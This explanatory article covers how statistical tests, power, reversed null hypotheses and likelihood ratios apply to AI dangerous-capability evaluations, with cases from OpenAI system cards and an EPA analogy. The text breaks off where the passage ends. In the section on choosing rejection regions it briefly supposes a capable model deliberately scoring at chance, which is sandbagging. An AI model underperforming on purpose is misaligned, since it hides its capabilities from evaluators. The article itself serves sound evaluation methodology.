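# Statistical tests in AI capability evaluations: what they show, and whether they need a stated alternative

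## What capability evaluations measure and what a significance test reports

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or can help a person do, on set tasks. Most interest is in capabilities that could cause serious harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, lists the usual subjects as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated offensive cyber operations, and autonomous AI research.

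Developers use these evaluations to make decisions about safeguards and release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that name certain capabilities in advance, such as significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to build a biological weapon, and treat them as intolerable without sufficient safeguards. If an evaluation shows that a model has one of these capabilities, the developer has to add safeguards or reconsider releasing it. The European Union's code of practice for AI providers also calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of each serious risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) and studies with human participants as examples. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the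 Washington think tank CSIS, evaluators need to find out how much risk a model adds to the tools that an attacker already has.

Evaluators often report their results as a p-value or as "no statistically significant difference". Both come from statistical theory that is about a century old, and both are easy to misread.

### Three designs

The cheapest design is the question set, or benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers that a computer can score. Developers commonly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose questions cover knowledge that might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A developer can run a question set quickly and compare the new model's score with that of an older model already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such automated tests often give only a partial view of what a model can do.

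In a second design, the evaluator gives the model a longer task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, has it try repeatedly, and counts the successes. Repetition matters because a model's output varies from run to run, so a single success or failure may be due to chance.

The third is the uplift trial, in which some participants attempt a task with the model, others attempt it without, and the evaluator compares their results. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory experiment with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. These results are compatible, since writing a protocol and carrying one out are different tasks. But the effects that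 the second result rules out depend on definitions that the phrase "no significant effect" leaves unstated.

All of these designs can be reduced to counting successes. In statistics, a trial is one attempt, scored as success or failure and counted as one independent observation. Here, a trial can be one question, one run at the practice network, or one participant's effort in the laboratory. The evaluator sees the success rate in a limited number of trials and wants to know the true rate, which is the rate that would emerge if the trials continued indefinitely.

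### A worked example: 34 correct answers out of 100

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 34 right. Random guessing would get 25 right on average. Does the model have any ability in the subject, or was the higher score due to chance?

The null hypothesis is the hypothesis under which the evaluator computes the p-value. Here, the null hypothesis is that the model guesses, so each answer independently has a 25% chance of being right. A null hypothesis is usually that there is "no effect", but it doesn't have to be. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that one can equally well test the hypothesis that an effect has some other size, or that it is no greater than a particular amount.

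The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Only high scores count against guessing, so the relevant results are 34, 35 and so on up to 100:

p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100−k), summed from k = 34 to k = 100, ≈ 0.028

In a spreadsheet, =1-BINOM.DIST(33,100,0.25,TRUE) gives the same number. This is a one-sided p-value because it counts only scores of 34 or higher, not unusually low ones. The definition includes all scores "at least as extreme" as the observed one because, when there are many possible scores, each is fairly improbable. A guesser gets exactly 34 correct answers about 1.1% of the time, but even 25, the most probable score, occurs only 9% of the time.

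The significance level, α, is the limit the evaluator sets on how often they will reject a true null hypothesis. With α = 0.05, the evaluator looks for the lowest cut-off that a guesser would reach no more than 5% of the time. A guesser scores 32 or more with probability 0.069, which is above the limit, and 33 or more with probability 0.045, which is within it. The evaluator therefore rejects the hypothesis of guessing at any score of 33 or more, including 34. Greenland and colleagues stress that the evaluator fixes α as part of the design, before seeing any data, whereas p is calculated from the data.

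Nothing so far has required a view about what the model can do if it is not guessing. That changes with the next question, which is how often this test would detect a model that does know something. There is no answer until someone says how much it knows. An alternative hypothesis is a rival to the null, definite enough to say how probable the data would be if it were true, and power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. For the cut-off of 33:

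| True success rate | Probability of 33 or more correct |
| --- | --- |
| 25% (the null hypothesis) | 0.045 |
| 30% | 0.289 |
| 35% | 0.697 |
| 40% | 0.938 |

The p-value of 0.028 does not depend on which of the lower rows the evaluator had in mind, or on whether the evaluator had any in mind. Power differs from row to row, so saying that a test "has 94% power" is incomplete without the alternative for which that power was calculated.

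A test's power on a given question set depends on the alternative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports simulated power for eight safety question sets, which are scored by counting harmful responses instead of correct answers. When the alternative was that one model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, and reaching 80% would have taken about 3,679 prompts for each model. When the alternative was rates of 8% and 4%, half of the same question sets had adequate power.

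A likelihood ratio also needs two hypotheses, because it is the probability of the observed data under one divided by their probability under the other. A model with a true rate of 40% scores exactly 34 with probability 0.039, and a guesser does so with probability 0.011, so the ratio is about 3.5 in favour of 40%. Many statisticians, though not all, hold that evidence has to compare two hypotheses in this way, which would mean that a p-value on its own does not measure evidence.

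A confidence interval gives all the success rates that are reasonably compatible with the data, whereas a test checks only one. For a score of 34 out of 100, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval from 24.8% to 44.2%. The 95% means that, over many valid uses of the method, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This interval just includes 25%, although the test rejected 25%, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, while the one-sided test allowed 5% for high scores alone. A one-sided interval would start at about 26% and so exclude 25%.

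Some developers of AI evaluation tools now prefer to report estimates and their intervals first. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package that does this but still supports p-values, because many researchers and publication venues may expect them.

An evaluator who runs many tests is more likely to get at least one significant result by chance. If eighteen null hypotheses are all true and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one yields p ≤ 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. A multiple-comparison correction allows for this by setting a stricter significance level. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides α by the number of tests. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a safety study of AI agents, compared six models across three pairs of prompting conditions, so it lowered its level from 0.05 to 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. Sixteen of the eighteen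 comparisons were still significant. The score of 34 would not have been, because its p-value is ten times the corrected level. The correction lowers power, more so as the number of tests grows.

### Fisher's test and Neyman and Pearson's

The example ran together two procedures that their inventors regarded as rivals.

The significance test, which Ronald Fisher popularised in the 1920s, works with one hypothesis. The researcher picks a suitable test, states the null hypothesis and computes the p-value. The smaller the p-value, the stronger the case against the null. If it is very small, either something rare has happened or the null hypothesis is wrong. According to Perezgonzalez (2015), in *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, Fisher needed no alternative beyond the denial of the null, and never worked out a mathematical procedure for controlling a test's sensitivity. On this reading, 34 correct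 answers give some reason to doubt that the model is guessing, and 40, with a p-value of about 0.0007, would give much more.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson argued in 1933 that no test based on probability can by itself provide valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true (quoted in Lew, 2013, *To P or not to P*). They proposed instead to "search for rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep mistakes rare in the long run. Their hypothesis test is a rule for choosing between two hypotheses. Before collecting data, the researcher states the alternative, sets α, decides how much power is enough (80% is the customary minimum), and uses these to work out the sample size and the cut-off. After that, there is little left to interpret. Scores of 34 and 40 both exceed the cut-off of 33, so they lead to the same decision, and it would be a mistake to call the second rejection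 stronger.

The two schools disagree most about a score that falls short of significance, such as 30. Fisher held that such a result could be set aside and never established the null hypothesis. For Neyman and Pearson, the conclusion depends on the test's power. If the alternative that matters is a true rate of 40%, the power was 0.94, and the evaluator may act as though the model were guessing. If the alternative is 30%, the power was 0.29, and the evaluator should conclude nothing. Strictly, the evaluator should not have run the test with so few questions, since 80% power against a rate of 30% takes nearly five hundred.

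Most researchers today use neither of these methods. They compare a p-value with 0.05 and announce a decision, but also treat the size of the p-value as a grade of evidence, usually without having named an alternative or calculated the power. Textbooks teach this mixture as a single method called null hypothesis significance testing. Lew calls it an accidental and dysfunctional hybrid, and Perezgonzalez finds that most versions follow Neyman and Pearson in procedure and Fisher in philosophy. The confusion may do limited damage when a study rejects its null hypothesis. It is worse when a safety evaluation finds nothing, because the hybrid lets an evaluator accept the null hypothesis without calculating the power. Neyman and Pearson sometimes allowed researchers to accept the null hypothesis, but only with that calculation.

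### What a p-value is not

The p-value of 0.028 is calculated by assuming that the model is guessing, so it is not the probability that the model is guessing. The most common mistake is to read it as that probability. To calculate the probability that a model is guessing, one needs to know how common guessers were before the test. Suppose an evaluator gives the 100-question test to 100 models, of which 90 guess and 10 have a true rate of 40%. On average, the rule rejects guessing for about 4 of the guessers (90 × 0.045) and about 9.4 of the other models (10 × 0.94). Roughly three in ten of the rejections are therefore wrong, even though the significance level was 5%. If the ten models have a true rate of only 30%, nearly six in ten rejections are wrong.

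A p-value also does not give the size of an effect. A model that answers 2,600 of 10,000 questions correctly beats guessing by one percentage point, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.011. The model that answered 34 of 100 correctly beat guessing by nine points but has a larger p-value. The p-value depends on both sample size and effect size, so a reader cannot work out either from the p-value alone.

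Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value is a test of all the assumptions behind the calculation together, not just of the null hypothesis. A model might score 34 because some of the questions were in its training data, or because the evaluator ran several versions of the test and reported the best result. The p-value would be small in either case, and no one could tell the cause from it.

Experts make these mistakes too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians. In one survey, people judged six statements about a significant result, all of them false. Every psychology student got at least one wrong, as did 89.7% of the research psychologists and 80% of the methodology instructors. The studies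 differ too much in their questions and samples to yield a single error rate, but misreadings were common in all the groups.

For dangerous capabilities, the error that matters most is probably reading "not significant" as "no effect". A large p-value means only that the data would not be unusual if the null hypothesis were true, and they may be no more unusual under a hypothesis that should worry the evaluator. An evaluator who wants to support a claim that a difference is too small to matter needs an equivalence test. How the evaluator presents the result also makes some difference. In work that Lytsy and colleagues cover, 39% of Australian students took a non-significant result to mean no effect when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

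## Writing a claim about a model as a testable hypothesis

Suppose an evaluator has a model try 40 times to break into a practice computer network, and it fails every time. The evaluator wants to report that the model can't break in. Whether a test can support that claim depends on the null hypothesis.

One candidate is that the model's true success rate is exactly zero. Only successes count against this hypothesis, so if all 40 attempts fail, the p-value is the probability of zero or more successes, which is 1. The data fit the hypothesis perfectly, as would any unbroken run of failures, even a run of two. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would also fail 40 times in a row nearly 30% of the time, and the p-value would then be 1 as well.

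Another candidate null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at least 5% of the time, so failures count against it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% fails all 40 attempts with probability 0.95^40, or about 0.13, and a model with a higher rate is less likely to fail them all. The p-value is the largest of these probabilities, about 0.13, so at α = 0.05 the evaluator cannot reject this hypothesis either.

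Neither test justifies the claim that the capability is absent. A test of "never" can only show that the model can do the task, whereas a test of "at least 5%" can show that the rate is below 5%, given enough attempts (a later section works out how many). The evaluator can already report the weaker claim that the rate is below 10%, because the 40 failures give a p-value of 0.9^40, or about 0.015, against "at least 10%".

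### Four forms of claim

An evaluator who wants to establish a claim has to make its opposite the null hypothesis and try to reject it. The significance level then limits how often the evaluator will make the claim when it is false.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Mistake that α limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The success rate is above zero | The rate is zero | Reporting a capability that the model lacks |
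| The success rate is below p0 | The rate is p0 or higher | Certifying a model as safe when it has the capability |
| Two success rates differ | The rates are equal | Reporting a difference that does not exist |
| Two success rates differ by less than a margin | The rates differ by the margin or more | Calling a difference negligible when it is not |

The threshold rate, p0, is the lowest success rate at which a capability would count as present. An absence claim is the claim that a model's success rate is below p0. The two rates in the lower rows might be those of two models, or of people working with and without a model.

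In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi write the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test of whether the rate is below a threshold p0. They argue that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely rigorous evidence that it cannot. When they applied their test to published data, several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

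A small estimated difference from a weak test does not show that the true difference is negligible. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how much prompt wording affects AI models that grade text, corrects this error in its own earlier version, which used three AI judges from one company and reported no effect on factuality tasks. With 24 judges, that conclusion no longer held. Only four of the factuality results fell within the margin of 0.02 that the researchers treat as negligible, and thirteen came from tests too weak to detect an effect as large as the one estimated. The researchers also disclose that they chose the margin after seeing the first judge's results. Someone who has seen the data can pick a margin just wide enough to contain them, in which case α no longer limits the false-positive rate.

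### Reversing the null hypothesis

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has dealt with the same choice in regulating wastewater. Under its permit programme, dischargers test their wastewater on water fleas, minnows and other organisms, and compare the results with a control group. In the traditional analysis, the null hypothesis is that the wastewater is not toxic. With α at 0.05, harmless wastewater fails at most 5% of the time. But EPA (2024) acknowledges in a training course that it had never formally limited how often toxic wastewater could pass. A discharger who ran an imprecise test could pass with toxic wastewater, because even a large difference from the control group might not reach significance.

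In 2010 the agency offered a second method, whose null hypothesis is that the wastewater is toxic. The EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) defines toxic as an effect of at least 25% in chronic toxicity tests and at least 20% in acute toxicity tests. The significance level now limits the chance of passing toxic wastewater. Poor data no longer benefit the discharger, because only precise results can reject the null hypothesis. A discharger with clean wastewater therefore has a reason to run more replicates.

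The same thing happens when an AI developer tests for a dangerous capability. If the null hypothesis is that the new model is no more capable than an older, safe one, a small evaluation helps the developer, because it will probably fail to reject that hypothesis. The null hypothesis could instead be that the model succeeds at least 5% of the time. Five failures in five attempts would then give a p-value of 0.77, which is far too high to show that the success rate is below 5%.

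A conference paper, *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, objects that reversing the null hypothesis means presuming every sample toxic until proven otherwise, which makes false failures more likely. The objection has some merit, and it also applies to AI evaluations. With 40 attempts and a threshold of 10%, an evaluator can reject "at least 10%" only if there are no successes. A model with a true success rate of 2% would have no successes only about 45% of the time.

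EPA limited both errors. It aimed for wastewater with an effect of 10% or less to fail no more than 5% of the time. To achieve this with ordinary laboratory data, the agency had to accept a significance level as high as 0.25 for some tests, so wastewater exactly at the toxic threshold could pass one time in four. Reversing the null hypothesis lets the tester set a limit on the dangerous error, but the test is strict only if that limit is low.

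### One success against many failures

One verified success refutes the claim that a model never succeeds, but no finite number of failures can prove it, because a low enough nonzero success rate could always explain them. A model with a success rate of 0.1% has a 96% chance of failing 40 attempts in a row, and one with a success rate of one in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of failing 10,000 in a row.

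A recorded success can be a grading error. If an automatic grader wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, a model that fails all 40 attempts still has a 33% chance of at least one recorded success. One recorded success out of 40 is therefore weak evidence that the model can do the task until someone reads the transcript or reproduces the result.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* quantifies this asymmetry. It compares the hypothesis that a model can produce a harmful output under some form of elicitation (the prompting, tools and training used to bring out what a model can do) with the hypothesis that it cannot produce it under any. The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by the false-positive probability for a reproduced success, which is 100 if that probability is 1%, and a ratio of about 1 for a run with no successes, however long the run. The figure of 100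 is an upper limit, since it assumes that a capable model would always yield the success. If a capable model would do so only 10% of the time, a success is still much more informative than finding nothing, with a ratio of 0.10/0.01 = 10 compared with 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91.

A test can show that a rate is below a stated bound, but not that it is exactly zero or that two rates are exactly equal. The rule students often learn, that one can never prove a null hypothesis, holds only for these exact claims. The 40 failures established that the rate is below 10% in the same sense that any significant result establishes its claim. A longer run gives a tighter bound. According to the same paper, no harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%. An evaluator who says that absence is impossible to demonstrate is therefore either thinking of an exact zero or has made the claim the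 null hypothesis instead of the alternative.

### Where the threshold comes from

The value of p0 has to come from an account of how the capability would cause harm, not from statistics. CSIS recommends that evaluators state the harmful outcome, the actor, the actor's existing resources, and the bottleneck the model removes.

These details can change p0 a great deal. Suppose the evaluator will tolerate a 5% chance that an attacker succeeds. If the attacker gets one attempt, p0 is 5%. If the attacker can try 100 times without being caught, and the attempts are independent, a success rate of 1% per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep the overall chance at 5%, p0 must be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. So 40 failures are nearly enough to show that the success rate is below p0 for the first attacker, but they provide almost no evidence that it is below p0 for the second.

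Evaluators often cannot observe the outcome that matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that nobody can check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Evaluators can instead measure whether the model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. No formula converts a tolerable rate of weapon-building into a score on such a test, so evaluators have to use judgement to set the threshold for this proxy.

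In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti discusses OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people with biological tasks. OpenAI treated an expert score of at least 8 out of 10 as a reason for increased concern, but its researchers said this number was fairly arbitrary. Righetti doubts that a much better experiment would settle which results should cause concern. Even if non-experts tried to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, people might disagree about whether a 5% or a 50% success rate justified drastic action.

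An arbitrary threshold is still useful if the evaluator fixes it before the test, because others can then dispute the number separately from the result. EPA openly describes its margins as regulatory decisions, and it tells permit writers and dischargers to choose the method of analysis before testing begins.

### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview

In 2024 OpenAI rated its model o1-preview as a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high" rating would have meant that the model could enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a known threat. Under its policy, OpenAI could not have released the model until it had reduced that risk. The company argued that making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. It had not finished its laboratory study, so it cited three multiple-choice tests.

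Righetti asked whether each test is clearly easier than the real threat, which here is helping a novice in a laboratory, and whether the model clearly fails it. An absence claim requires both, because a model that cannot do an easier test presumably cannot do the real task either. Whether the model clearly fails is a statistical question, and answering it requires a p0.

ProtocolQA, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, was probably easier than helping a novice. But the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access, so it did not fail. A near-final version scored 69% on a test of practical know-how built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI gave no expert score for that test, so readers had no threshold for judging the result.

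The third test, on planning DNA cloning experiments, looks better for OpenAI. The model scored 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. Its 16 correct answers out of 41 are enough to reject the hypothesis that its true accuracy is at least 60%, with a p-value of about 0.005. But a model could clearly fail this test and still help a novice, because experts need specialised software and 10 to 60 minutes for each problem, and making some viruses may involve easier cloning than this, or none. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of high risk, and was not sure that OpenAI could. His criticism of the argument doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

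In the earlier essay, Righetti complained that capability tests work in only one direction, since a model that fails is probably safe but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. This is consistent with the statistical rule that a success is conclusive and a failure isn't, because the rule is about whether the model can do the test, while Righetti's complaint is about whether it can do the harder task the test stands for. Failing the test implies that the model can't do the harder task either, but only if the failure is genuine.

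OpenAI has since stopped claiming that its leading models lack High capability in biology. It gave a High rating to GPT-Rosalind-6, a biological research model released to approved organisations in October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which removes the help that multiple-choice options give. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.0% on a biological-risk test built with Gryphon, against an indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that safety training may hide what the model knows. This is the cautious choice because it makes it harder to support a claim that the model lacks the capability. The model passed the High threshold on three of four tests.

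The argument over claims that a model lacks a capability now concerns other thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach" it. Righetti's two questions apply to the claim about Sol as they did to the one about o1-preview.

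Some of the newer tests have no evident threshold. EUREKA-Bench, for example, has models invent methods in computational biology. OpenAI describes it as an exploratory evaluation and a "useful proxy" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Such a test can track progress, but it cannot support a claim that a model lacks a capability until someone specifies the threshold p0.

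thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's safety summary for that model "cannot rule out" various thresholds. This is the right wording for an evaluator who has tested "the rate is at least p0" and failed to reject it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. "Unlikely" describes the probability of a hypothesis, which no p-value can provide, so Anthropic has to support the claim with a broader argument.

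### Claims about any elicitation

A success rate describes a model together with the prompts, tools and safeguards used in the test. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. Yet Infobae reports that, when refusals earned no credit, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on the biological-risk test and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. For the same reason, outside testers now examine several configurations of one model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers variants with full safeguards and an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards.

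The claim that a model cannot do something under any elicitation covers every possible configuration, including those nobody has invented. Forty failures with one set of prompts and tools bound the success rate only for that set, and forty thousand would bound it more tightly without testing any other set. An untried set can give a very different result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a model whose score on a hacking test rose from 5% to 71% with better tools. They conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) likewise models capability testing as a way of estimating a lower bound.

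That conclusion is right about what a model could ever do, but it is too strong for a stated procedure, where a clean run gives an upper bound. An evaluator can also cover more than one procedure by defining a family of them in advance and testing a sample. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family. Such a guarantee covers only the family that the evaluator defined.

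A testable version of the claim would name an actor, a budget and a set of tools. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse, if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can gain this advantage by using versions of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. But Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to draw out everything a model can do.

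The unrestricted claim needs support beyond sampling. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests showing a margin of safety large enough that the model would not become dangerous even with substantially better tools. Its example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. It predicts that this approach will stop working as models improve, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

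## Why many statisticians hold that evidence needs a stated alternative

Many statisticians think that evidence has to favour one hypothesis over another. An evaluator who tests whether a model succeeds at least 5% of the time has already said which success rates would matter, but one who tests whether a model is guessing often has no specific alternative in mind. Without an alternative, these statisticians argue, even a very small p-value cannot measure evidence.

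*On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) traces the argument for a stated alternative to a 1926 letter from William Gosset, the brewer who invented the t-test, to Egon Pearson. In the letter, written a year after the textbook that made Fisher's tests popular, Gosset said that people become much more inclined to give up a hypothesis when an alternative is available. By 1938 Pearson had turned this into a rule, writing that the only valid reason to reject a statistical hypothesis is that some alternative gives the observations a higher probability.

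Researchers usually concluded that a null hypothesis was false when they observed something that would be rare if it were true. Berkson (1942), in *Tests of significance considered as evidence*, called this reasoning "basically illogical". Berkson thought the rarity mattered only if some plausible alternative would make the event relatively frequent.

Every exact score on a long test is rare, which is why a p-value counts all the scores at least as extreme as the observed one. But someone has to decide which scores count as extreme. Rouder, Morey and colleagues, in *The p < .05 Rule and the Hidden Costs of the Free Lunch in Inference*, recount Neyman's objection that a region in the middle can be just as rare as one at the edge. On a test of 2,500 two-option questions, a guesser gets 1,250 right on average, and scores 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 about 4.8% of the time. An evaluator could reject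 guessing whenever a model gets one of those three scores, and would wrongly reject it less than 5% of the time. Nobody does this, because evaluators assume that a model that isn't guessing would score further from 1,250. That assumption is a vague alternative hypothesis. An evaluator who suspected a capable model of deliberately aiming for a chance score would have some reason to reject guessing when the score falls in the middle.

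Lehmann writes in *Theories of Testing Hypotheses* that Fisher never asked why he used his test statistics and not others. Neyman and Pearson answered that question by choosing the test with the most power against the stated alternative.

Berkson also defended the inference, which Fisher rejected, that an event that is frequent under the null hypothesis is prima facie evidence for that hypothesis. He held that how convincing this evidence is depends partly on the sample size. Fisher replied in the same journal with *Note on Dr. Berkson's Criticism of Tests of Significance* (1943).

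### The law of likelihood

The philosopher Ian Hacking formulated a general principle for comparing hypotheses, called the law of likelihood. As *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* states it, data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio is the degree of support. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards developed the idea, and the biostatistician Richard Royall popularised it in a 1997 book.

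The main reason for accepting the law comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds after the data = likelihood ratio × odds before the data

Before a test, two evaluators may disagree about how probable it is that a model can do a task. If they agree on which two hypotheses to compare, they will still agree on how far the result should shift the odds. Goodman (1993), in *p Values, Hypothesis Tests, and Likelihood*, stresses that the likelihood ratio is completely separate from the prior odds, so people can use it without accepting anyone's prior opinion.

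Royall added fixed thresholds. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* explains that he counted data as strong evidence for one hypothesis over another if the first made the data at least k times as probable as the second did. One of his values for k was 8, which means that ratios between 1/8 and 8 are not strong evidence for either hypothesis. Royall's thresholds separate data that favour the null hypothesis from data that favour neither hypothesis, whereas both count as "not significant" in a conventional test.

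*Evidence and scientific research* (Goodman and Royall, 1988) argues that measuring evidence requires observations and two competing explanations of them. A p-value is calculated under only one explanation. Goodman also objects that it depends on results nobody observed. The p-value for 34 correct answers out of 100 includes the probabilities of scoring 35, 36 and so on, whereas a likelihood ratio uses only the probability of scoring 34 under each explanation.

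Goodman compares this to a school that reports a student who ranks 15th out of 100 as "within the top 15 percent". The phrase suggests that the student could be anywhere in that group, even though the student is known to be at the bottom of it. Similarly, a result with p = 0.05 is the least extreme of the results that the 0.05 covers. Treating it as typical of those results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

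### A score of 52% on 2,500 questions

Suppose a model answers the 2,500 two-option questions and gets 1,300 right, or 52%. The null hypothesis is that it guesses, with a true rate of 50%. Guessers average 1,250 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(2,500 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 25, so the model's score is two standard deviations above their average:

z = (1,300 − 1,250) / 25 = 2

The two-sided p-value, the probability under guessing of a score at least this far from 1,250 in either direction, is about 0.046. At α = 0.05, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis of guessing.

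Now suppose the evaluator names an alternative, that the model's true rate is 55%. The number of ways to get 1,300 questions right is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels:

P(1,300 if 55%) / P(1,300 if 50%) = (0.55/0.50)^1300 × (0.45/0.50)^1200 ≈ 0.080

In a spreadsheet, =EXP(1300*LN(1.1)+1200*LN(0.9)) gives the same number. The score is about 12.5 times as probable if the model is guessing as it is if the model's true rate is 55%. Models with a true rate of 55% average 1,375 correct answers, also with a standard deviation of about 25, so a score of 1,300 is three standard deviations from their average but only two from the average for guessing.

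Other alternatives give other answers:

| Alternative | What a score of 1,300 favours |
| --- | --- |
| 51% | The alternative, by 4.5 to 1 |
| 52% | The alternative, by 7.4 to 1 |
| 53% | The alternative, by 4.5 to 1 |
| 54% | Neither |
| 55% | Guessing, by 12.5 to 1 |

So a result can be statistically significant and still favour the null hypothesis over a particular alternative. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. It becomes more severe as the test gets longer. All four scores below have z = 2, and so a p-value of about 0.046, but they give very different comparisons between 55% and 50%:

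| Questions | Correct answers | What the score favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60 (60%) | 55%, by 4.5 to 1 |
| 400 | 220 (55%) | 55%, by 7.4 to 1 |
| 2,500 | 1,300 (52%) | 50%, by 12.5 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 (51%) | 50%, by about 13 trillion to 1 |

With more questions, a smaller departure from 50% is enough to reach z = 2. With enough questions, an observed rate that just reaches z = 2 is much closer to 50% than to 55%, although it is still too far from 50% for chance to explain easily.

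*Why p-values should be interpreted as p-values and not as measures of evidence* (Lakens, 2021) explains the paradox through power. If a test has 99% power against some alternative, that alternative would usually produce a p-value far below 0.04. A p-value of exactly 0.04 is then more probable if the null hypothesis is true than if the alternative is. The 2,500-question test has about 99.9% power against 55%, so a barely significant result would be unlikely under that alternative.

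The p-value and the likelihood ratio are consistent here, because the p-value measures how well 50% fits the data, while the ratio compares that fit with the fit of 55%. Both rates may fit poorly. A developer who had said in advance that only rates of 55% or more would matter could be reassured by a score of 52%, despite the significant p-value. But the developer would be wrong to conclude that the model is guessing, since the data favour every rate from 51% to 53% over 50%.

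### How much evidence p = 0.05 can represent

Even without choosing an alternative, one can use a p-value to calculate the strongest evidence the data could provide against the null hypothesis. The alternative that fits the data best sets the true rate equal to the observed rate. If the scores approximately follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio for that alternative over the null is e^(z²/2). A two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.96, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.8.

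Kager and Meester (2024), in *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities*, checked how far this holds for counts of successes, which the normal distribution only approximates. For a null hypothesis of 50% and at least 23 trials, the likelihood ratio favoring any alternative over the null is at most 7.5 at p = 0.05. Null hypotheses further from 50% can need more trials, up to 1,527 for the rates they list. With enough trials, a result with p = 0.05 therefore falls short of Royall's threshold of 8 for any alternative. Under the normal approximation, the maximum ratio is 27.6 at p = 0.01 and 224 at p = 0.001.

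These maximums are generous to the alternative, because they let someone choose it after seeing the score. Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published a lower limit in 2001 that treats the p-value itself as the observation. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally probable, so the density is 1 everywhere. If the alternative is true, small p-values are more common, and the calculation assumes that their density has the form ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1. The choice of ξ that most favours the alternative is −1/ln p, and it gives a ratio of

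1 / (−e · p · ln p)

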